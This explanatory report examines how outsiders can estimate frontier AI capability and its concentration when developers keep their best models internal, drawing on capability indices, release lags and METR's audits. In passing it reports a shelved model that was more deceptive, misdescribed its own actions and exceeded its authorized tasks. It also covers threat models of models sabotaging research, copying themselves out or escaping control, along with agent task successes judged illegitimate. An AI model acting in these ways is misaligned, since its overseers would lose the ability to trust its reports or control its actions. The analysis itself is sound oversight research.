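# Can outsiders measure frontier AI capability when the strongest systems are used only inside their developers?

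## What internal deployment is and what it hides

Companies that build large AI models usually use them in-house before anyone else can. Engineers write code with a new model and researchers run experiments with it. Customers receive it months later, often with restrictions added, or sometimes not at all. This use of a model inside the organisation that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not a release follows. Most of what the public knows about AI capability comes from released models, because those are the ones anyone can test. The public is therefore uncertain about frontier capability, which is what the most capable existing models can do, released or not. It is also uncertain about concentration, which is how far that capability, or the resources that produce it, is held by a few organisations.

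### Where the boundary lies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts that wording and collects some variants. Meta's covers models that only Meta personnel can use, while another allows for a few outside experts. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) generally took "internal" to mean closed to the public and to customers, though not necessarily to government agencies. So a model that a government agency is trying out can count as internal under one definition and external under another.

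Pre-release testing differs from internal deployment in that its purpose is to find out what a model does, not to get work out of it. In practice the two overlap, and outsiders find them hard to tell apart. OpenAI finished GPT-4 about six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues count those months as internal availability, while Field and colleagues describe them as safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

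In a limited release, the developer gives the model to chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* Some outsiders have then used the model, though there may be limits on what they can say about it.

Shelving a model means deciding not to release it to customers. The developer still has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can study them, build on them or keep using them.

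### From training to release

Training is the first stage. The developer feeds a network a huge quantity of text and then improves it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks. Outsiders can watch data centres being built and listen to executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked to Big Technology about a new base model, code-named Spud, before OpenAI had released it. Occasionally a company discloses more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks that summer and had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, but it gave no indication of how good the resulting model would be.

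Then staff begin to use the model, often while testing continues. The developer can let them use it before adding the safeguards that customers get. Stix and colleagues give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. They also think it plausible that internal systems will get access to the company's code and computing clusters, though they concede they had no public evidence of what permissions these systems have. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs because it considered these the highest-risk work.

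Outsiders see least while a model is used only inside its developer. Once a model is on sale, users find its faults in public and companies often respond with fixes. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. The public tends to learn about internal use late and by accident. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. An academic paper revealed that Meta was using a tool, TestGen-LLM, on the code of Instagram and Facebook. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to outsiders. In most known cases, outsiders could estimate the lag only after it had ended.

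Limited release often comes next, followed by general release. Anyone can then test the product, but it can be weaker than the underlying model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic lifts some safeguards for Mythos only. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release in September 2026 but at first opened its advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, so an ordinary account holder who measures Astra's hacking skill will underestimate it. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", which doesn't rule out a stronger model in-house. The hidden gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best released one, and public rankings allow some estimates of its size.

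### Why developers hold models back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example from 2026 of a model withheld over safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep refining it for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The public learned all of this from OpenAI's account of its own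 tests.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The next day it published a document that, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), described GPT-6.1 as postponed to allow more time to meet safety criteria, although the model had earlier been described as shelved.

Security is a separate reason, although developers often give both together. OpenAI delayed parts of the first Astra's development and release for several weeks after concluding that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. During the delay, it strengthened protections against criminal use and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Theft is another worry. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a foreign state that wants to reach the frontier has to steal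 an internal model, because the frontier has moved on by the time a model is released. The risk of theft gives a developer some reason to keep quiet about what it has.

Governments can also restrict access to models, by request or by order. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* (TechCentral) reports that an export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

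The closest 2026 example of a developer withholding a model because of serving costs is unconfirmed. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, citing cybersecurity risk, Big Technology asked whether the real reason was a shortage of computing power to run the model for the public, but offered no evidence either way. The economic motive is at least plausible, since chips used to serve customers are unavailable for experiments. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries.

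Commercial advantage came up in 12 of those 25 interviews, more than any other reason for keeping research-capable models inside. Selling such a model would give rivals the tool that speeds up the developer's own research. There is no clear public case of this from 2026, but we would hardly expect one, because a company with this motive gains nothing by announcing it and can usually cite a respectable safety reason instead. The Mythos decision is consistent with cyber risk, scarce computing, commercial advantage, or any mix of them, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each mattered.

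### Why non-release does not settle the matter

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that a model can cause harm before it is released. Someone can steal the weights. Employees can misuse the model, and a few of them might decide in secret how to use a very powerful one. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's machines. A test shortly before public release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and disclose how they manage risk even for nonpublic models, though it accepted that openness sometimes weakens security. By November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson was saying much the same,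 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues built a longer argument around one part of this worry, the concentration of power in a few hands. Their first premise is that the most advanced systems exist inside their developers before they exist anywhere else, and that developers will have growing reasons to keep them there. The first part is close to true by definition, but the second is a forecast based on the value of automating AI researchers, the scarcest labour these companies employ, and on the idea that a company in a winner-takes-all race should not give competitors access to systems that would help them catch up.

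The second premise is that such a system speeds up work on its own successor. The paper gives a rough calculation. Suppose that better algorithms currently cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that an internal AI raises the factor to nine. The time t, in years, needed for one ordinary year's progress then satisfies 9^t = 3, so t is half a year. The paper calls this tripling the rate of progress, but it is only a doubling. Tripling the rate would require a factor of 27 a year, and an ordinary year's progress would then take four months. The factor of nine is assumed for illustration.

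Third, the speed-up could come almost entirely from software. The company would then not need to buy many more chips or much more electricity, which are the purchases outsiders have relied on to notice progress. The claim that progress would go unseen depends on this premise, which seems the most open to doubt because experiments need chips. Ten of the transcripts in the study by Field and colleagues mention that internal research competes with customer service for limited computing. A developer that diverted chips on a large scale might well show signs of it, such as slower products or a sudden rise in purchases, though outsiders could interpret those signs in several ways.

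The fourth premise is about who controls the AI systems. The whole company might have access, or a few teams, or only the leadership. Ordinary corporate abuse needs human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, and a traditional coup needs many conspirators. A small group with an AI workforce might need neither the intermediaries nor the conspirators. The fifth premise is that the usual counterweights would be too slow or too weak, because regulators take years to react and labour movements have little leverage over a company with few employees. The authors conclude that a company, or a faction within one, could accumulate economic and then political power "undetected and unconstrained", and in the worst case overthrow a government. They present this as a scenario and don't estimate its probability. Someone who finds the coup far-fetched can still accept the third premise, which alone would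 make frontier capability much harder to measure from outside.

### Does competition force release?

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 20 gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The leading argument for public release, found in ten transcripts, was financial pressure. One startup founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which means showing investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive". The pressure increases if a rival sells its best system. Because the sample is small and some interviewees were recruited through referrals, the split is a poor guide to opinion in the field, and the arguments are more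 useful than the count.

Events in 2026 partly support the reply. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing first to select partners and slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. GPT-6.2 Astra followed the shelved GPT-6.1 within two months. But competition only obliges a company to sell something better than its rivals do, which may be well short of the best it has. One interviewee expected developers to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models "distilled" from it, meaning smaller models trained on the large one's outputs. The company would still have revenue to show investors and regular launches for customers, while keeping the hidden gap between its internal and released models as wide as it liked. And if several leading developers hold back together, each faces less pressure to release.

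### Who is outside, and what they can see

An outsider is anyone without routine access to a developer's internal models, but some outsiders can learn much more about those models than others. The public can learn from released products, company announcements and the press. A rival has those sources too, along with its own experience of building similar systems and whatever it hears in the industry, where some interviewees said that insiders leak milestones and companies like to boast. An investor sees revenue and spending, and has to guess at capability from them.

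A contracted evaluator may test the unreleased model itself, which is the best view any outsider gets, but only with the developer's permission. The developer can withdraw it, and a government can press the developer to do so. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that Washington wanted American systems secure before the companies shared their models with partners abroad.

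Regulators see what developers volunteer or are legally required to report. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind". In June 2026, an executive order invited developers to give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models, partly in public documents and partly in private reports under new laws in California, New York and the European Union. With such access and reports, regulators could know a good deal that the public does not.

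Intelligence services can try to steal information that developers won't share. In 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models. A state with more resources could presumably get more, but would keep it secret.

Some of these outsiders observe capability directly, by testing a model or seeing its developer's own test results. The rest infer it from observable proxies, such as chip purchases. Direct observation involves less guesswork, but somebody can usually refuse access. Chips and power lines are harder to hide, but they give only a rough idea of what a model can do. The cases that follow begin with direct observation, such as rankings and evaluators' tests, and move on to proxies, such as electricity and share prices. Disclosure laws, leaks and state secrecy come last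 because they affect how much outsiders can see by any of these methods.

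## Public capability rankings and the models they leave out

People who want to know which AI company is ahead will probably start with a public ranking. Most rankings rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with agreed marking. A single benchmark can separate models only for a short time, because most score close to zero when it is new and eventually the best ones all score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch publishes its method, its scores and their margins of error, so the index is a good case for examining how much outsiders lose when a ranking can only include the models they can test.

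### How the index works

The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. If enough students take both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, and a student who took only one can still be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes applying the same procedure to 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind, one of the ranked companies, and has co-authors from DeepMind's safety team, though Epoch has full rights over the index.

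Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. You therefore can't infer much about capability from a ten-percentage-point jump on one test unless you know the test's slope.

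Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Epoch uses only benchmark results as input and assumes nothing about a model's release date, its maker or the computing power behind it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

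The index's zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch observed that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time.

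*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. That seems right, and Epoch itself says only that equal steps should be equally impressive "in theory". The objection affects the ranking of models less than it affects any arithmetic with points. Converting points into months of progress helps somewhat, because months are a fixed unit, which the scale lacks.

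Old scores also change even when the models do not, because Epoch refits all scores when new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in a table that Epoch published after the summer of 2026, and 152 on Epoch's site in late November. GPT-5.2 went from 153.3 to 155.

### Which models get a score

By late November 2026 the index covered 242 models, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may report only their favorable results, so Epoch limits this bias by relying on its own tests and the independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. A developer can also tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, which will make its score too high.

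Almost everything in the index is a released model. Epoch sometimes tests a model shortly before launch, and its data include runs on pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, but this makes results available only slightly earlier. One of Epoch AI's tables lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians, as unreleased and gives no ECI score for it. Anthropic's Fable 5 appears in the summer 2026 scores, but Mythos 5, a less restricted version, does not. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

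Even Fable 5 was hard to test because its safeguards sometimes blocked harmless benchmark questions and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking company Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Testers who used Anthropic's API got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on the older model. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Neither approach measures what Anthropic's staff can do with the same underlying model and fewer restrictions.

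A public ranking therefore provides only a lower bound on the capability of the developer's best system. It does not measure how much more capable that system is, and tuning to benchmarks can make even the lower bound too high. The developer also controls the evidence available for ranking, since it can delay a release, add refusals or stop reporting its own results, and the ranking organisation cannot prevent this. The developer loses this control after release only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

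### The leaders and the rate of growth

In Epoch AI's figures for models released up to the beginning of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Fable 5's 90% range, 159.3 to 165.8, includes the other three models' scores. By late November, the best score on Epoch's site had reached 173. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, showed a best score of 174 and 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4 in March 2023.

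The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen by about 6.5 points between Fable 5's release in June and late November, but it rose by more than 10. Perhaps two points of the difference could come from refitting. The rest may be a real acceleration or just one unusually good model, and it would take several more releases to tell.

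Rankings can also disagree about who leads. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 53 points each on its own scale, which combines 10 tests, putting them in joint first place.

### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the gap between the best developer and the second best. It needs a score for each on the same scale, with margins of error. In the August figures, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, but each company's 90% range was around 6 points wide, so nobody could tell from these figures which company had the better released model. The measure also leaves out every developer below second place.

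Another approach is to count the developers within a set number of months of the leader, using each serious developer's best score and a rate of progress to convert points into months. At 14 points a year, a month is worth about 1.17 points. On the August scores, two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were within three months of the leader, counting the leader itself. A six-month limit adds Moonshot and Alibaba, both Chinese, for a total of four. An eight-month limit adds Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, for a total of eight. The same data can therefore suggest that two companies are far ahead or that the field is crowded, depending on the cut-off.

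Epoch applies a similar idea to open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four. The lag in months depends on when particular models come out, so both figures are worth quoting. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a lag of four to eight months for the period up to late 2025, but the figure came from external data, so it is at best a partial check.

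The measured lag probably understates how far open models are behind closed ones. Epoch sees some evidence that open-model developers tune more aggressively to benchmarks. The lag is also counted from the closed model's release. If its developer had already used it for six weeks, and the open model's developer published immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of about five and a half.

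Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms more weight. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, while four equal firms give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index suits computing power or revenue, because each firm has a share of a total. It makes no sense for ECI scores, because a score of 160 doesn't represent 160 units of some total capability, and moving the scale's arbitrary zero point would change every share.

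To calculate it, you need a figure for every sizeable firm and a decision about where the market ends. You also have to decide whether computing power that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. Private companies publish revenue only when they choose to, and outsiders have to estimate computing power from chip sales and data centres. A model that only staff use earns no revenue, so the revenue version misses it. The computing version counts the chips whatever they are running, but doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a secret successor.

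### A worked example

Suppose two developers have released models that score 167 and 165, and that scores rise by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, which is slightly above Epoch's estimate. If the first developer's best internal model is six months ahead of its released one, it scores 7.5 points higher, at 174.5. If the second developer's is one month ahead, it scores 166.25. The true gap between the developers is then 8.25 points, but the public ranking shows a gap of only 2.

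If the lags are swapped, the first developer's best model scores 168.25 and the second's scores 172.5, so the company ranked second publicly is ahead by 4.25 points.

AI that helps with AI research might also speed up internal progress before customers see any benefit. If the hidden months run at double speed, 2.5 points each, both errors grow:

| Illustrative case | First developer | Second developer | Actual leader |
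|---|---|---|---|
| Released models only | 167 | 165 | First, by 2 |
| First holds back six months, second one month | 174.5 | 166.25 | First, by 8.25 |
| First holds back one month, second six months | 168.25 | 172.5 | Second, by 4.25 |
| Six months and one month, at double speed | 182 | 167.5 | First, by 14.5 |
| One month and six months, at double speed | 169.5 | 180 | Second, by 10.5 |

In general, if both developers progress at the same rate,

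true gap = public gap + rate × (first developer's lag − second developer's lag)

Only the difference between the lags affects the gap between the companies. If both hold back their systems for six months, the public gap of 2 points is correct, although the public underestimates each company's capability by 7.5 points. An outsider can therefore be right about concentration while being quite wrong about frontier capability. By the same formula, if the first developer has a public lead of 2 points and capability rises by 1.25 points a month, the second is actually ahead once its lag exceeds the first's by more than 1.6 months, or about seven weeks. If progress is twice as fast, a difference of about three and a half weeks is enough.

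By Epoch's rough conversion, a model with a 2-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer than its rival can, and one with an 8.25-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long. On the public scores, both companies are within three months of the front, but a lead of 8.25 points equals 6.6 months, which leaves only the first developer within that range.

Real models arrive in steps, which the example smooths out. Just after a launch, a developer's best internal model may be the one it just released, so the hidden gap may be close to zero. Just before the next launch, the gap is a whole model generation. Safeguards can also create a gap without any release lag, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A known release lag is therefore a fair guide to the typical gap but doesn't reliably indicate its size on a given day.

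### What is known of release lags

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, twice the August gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. That period ends at the April announcement, when only selected partners got access. Ordinary customers waited until 9 June for Fable 5. The paper says that internal use before a possible release lasts "weeks or months" at frontier companies in general.

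OpenAI's o3 allows a check on this arithmetic. Epoch dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, so outsiders knew of the model for 117 days before they could use it. On release it scored 147.1, which was 4.4 points above OpenAI's o1, the best model available in December, at 142.7. Multiplying 117 days by 14 points a year predicts a gap of 4.5. The agreement is partly luck and partly circular, since Epoch fitted the trend to these models. OpenAI may also have improved o3 between December and April. Still, the result suggests that multiplying the lag by the rate of progress gives a sensible first estimate. It also puts the gap between OpenAI's internal and released models that winter at around 4 points, unless the company had something better than o3.

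Governments can lengthen the wait for public release, as the US government did with GPT-5.6 in June. Epoch lists the model's release date as 9 July, so the public got it at most a few weeks after the approved partners did. It is not known how long OpenAI's staff had used it before that. A shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so there is no lag to measure.

These delays are long compared with the time a model usually leads the index. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, but the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The wait for o3 was longer than any lead since GPT-4's. When leads are this short, a company can top the ranking simply because a rival has not yet released a better model that it already has.

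### Is the hidden gap small, or is it growing?

The known cases suggest a small gap between internal and released models. Lags of six weeks to four months correspond to between 1.6 and about 5 points, which is similar to the statistical error on a single score. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the gap small, since a model held back for four months may be second-rate by the time it goes on sale. If developers were steadily holding back more of their progress, the public trend might flatten, but in the second half of 2026 the record among released models rose faster than the trend.

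But the known cases are a biased sample. Outsiders learn of a lag when it ends or when a developer mentions it, so the longest lags are the least likely to be among them. Steady public growth also doesn't rule out a widening hidden gap. If a developer's internal models gain 30 points a year while its released models gain 15, the public sees a normal trend, but each year the gap grows by 15 points and the lag by six months.

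A doubling of speed would have a close precedent, since Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Outsiders could see that acceleration because it reached released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the same statistical framework to detect a sudden acceleration caused by AI automating AI research. With public data, though, detection would be delayed by at least the release lag, and it would fail if the developer released none of the improvement.

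The case for a growing gap rests mostly on the events of 2026, when developers and governments restricted several leading models, but there is also one direct comparison. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August report, notes that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. If scores on this test rose with ECI at the rates seen on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, for example, that difference would be worth 2.4 to 6.4 ECI points. However, the commentary also says that Model 2 may just be specialized for internal work.

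On balance, a typical gap of a few points fits the evidence from 2026 better than a very large one. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that requires internal scores from several dates. Anthropic has such scores. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company keeps its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It tests for acceleration by dividing the recent slope of its scores by the earlier slope, so a ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up. However, its data overlaps little with Epoch's public data, so an outsider can't directly place one of Anthropic's internal scores on the public scale.

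## METR's access to unreleased models in 2026

In 2026 one outside organisation, the Californian non-profit METR, which tests AI models, saw internal scores from several dates. Early in the year it used the best internal models of four developers, and from August to October it reviewed Anthropic's internal data on how fast the company's models were improving. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers let it use their models for free. It can sometimes test models without permission, and its *Featured Research* lists evaluations of DeepSeek's models that involved no company. To test an unreleased model it needs an invitation, and in both 2026 exercises the invitation came with conditions on what the public could read afterwards.

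### Four developers in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human permission, and the agents' capability was one part of that question. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before answering. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were progressing. Because METR assessed each company at a point in time, rather than a product before launch, the exercise covered models whether or not anyone planned to sell them.

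METR found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as it is when rebuilding an existing program. The agents did much worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used the agents.

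METR's executive summary does not compare the companies' internal models with public ones, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, gives a comparison from the full report. It compares time horizons, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. At the usual 50% rate, METR put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and judged that internal models were likely at 16 hours or more. At an 80% rate, the horizon was about an hour and a half for public models, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, and 3 to 4 hours for internal models.

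The 50% figures don't establish much, because 16 hours is well inside the range for public models. The 80% figures are more informative, because even 3 hours is above the top of the public range. By Epoch's rough conversion, the 80% figures put the hidden gap at 5 to 7 points, or four to six months of progress, and the 50% figures put it at 2 points or more. These estimates roughly agree with the gap of 1.6 to about 5 points suggested by known release lags, and they have the advantage of being based on tests of the models themselves. The window probably overlapped with Anthropic's in-house use of Claude Mythos Preview, which may explain the higher figures. All of these horizons could be somewhat too long, because METR reviewed the runs counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

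### What the companies could remove

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Until a company had approved any information for disclosure, it could leave the exercise for any reason, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. After that point, the company had no veto. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

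The right to leave silently makes the list of participants hard to interpret. Four companies appear in the report, but a fifth could have started and dropped out. If companies tend to leave when the results embarrass them, the published reports will mostly cover companies that found their results acceptable. The right may also matter even if no company uses it. METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It resisted redactions only when it thought the case for resisting was fairly strong, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

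Companies could also delete or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a deletion only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It reports that, apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. This gives readers some reassurance about risk but much less about capability. For example, a benchmark score for an unreleased model might be the best available evidence on the hidden gap but have no bearing on whether the model's agents could escape control. Under these rules, a company could remove that score without readers knowing.

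### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second exercise covered one company in far more depth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to, and how much of the speedup comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They did about as much work as two and a half full-time people would have, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

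METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and how much agents had spent on them. It also saw figures on the computation used to train models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, headcount, spending on AI agents, and how much code staff produced. METR read internal surveys and analyses and interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and helped with the analysis. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration.

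Even so, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. Anthropic's help with the analysis was useful, but it meant that METR depended on the company to explain the data METR was assessing.

### How much faster

Weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement, and Chan and Huamani mention some disagreement within the team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

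METR made a separate estimate from benchmarks alone. Using AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval accounts for statistical error but not for every analytical choice. Under alternative choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

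On that last point, the public data suggest the opposite, at least for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, almost the start of METR's comparison period, so by Epoch's estimate progress was already fast during the baseline. Multiplying the two accelerations together would be a mistake, because they come from different indices and different sets of developers. The indices may also measure somewhat different things. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If so, a speed-up on Anthropic's index could partly reflect faster progress in coding.

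### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already published a lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.7, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, the technical document that accompanies a release. METR's 1.9 is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies the recent ones as Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. These codenames are for METR's use, and Anthropic uses different ones internally. Model 2 appears to be the model of the same name that outscored Mythos 5 in Anthropic's August risk report. If so, it had finished training more than three months before METR published, and customers still didn't have it.

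A few new models can change the estimate, which is the slope of a recent trend line divided by the slope of an earlier one. They barely affect the earlier line, but the recent line covers only a year, so a few points at its far end can noticeably change its slope. For the ratio to rise from 1.7 to 1.9, the added models must on the whole have scored higher than the recent line predicted for their dates before they were included.

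Later scores also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scores used to rise by 1 point a month, and that nine months after the supposed change the newest released model is 15 points up. Either growth at the old pace plus a one-off jump of 6 points or steady growth at 1.67 points a month would produce that score, and it is hard to tell from the released models which is right. Three months later, the total gain would be 18 points under the first explanation and 20 under the second. If the developer has an unreleased model from that month, its score can show which explanation fits better.

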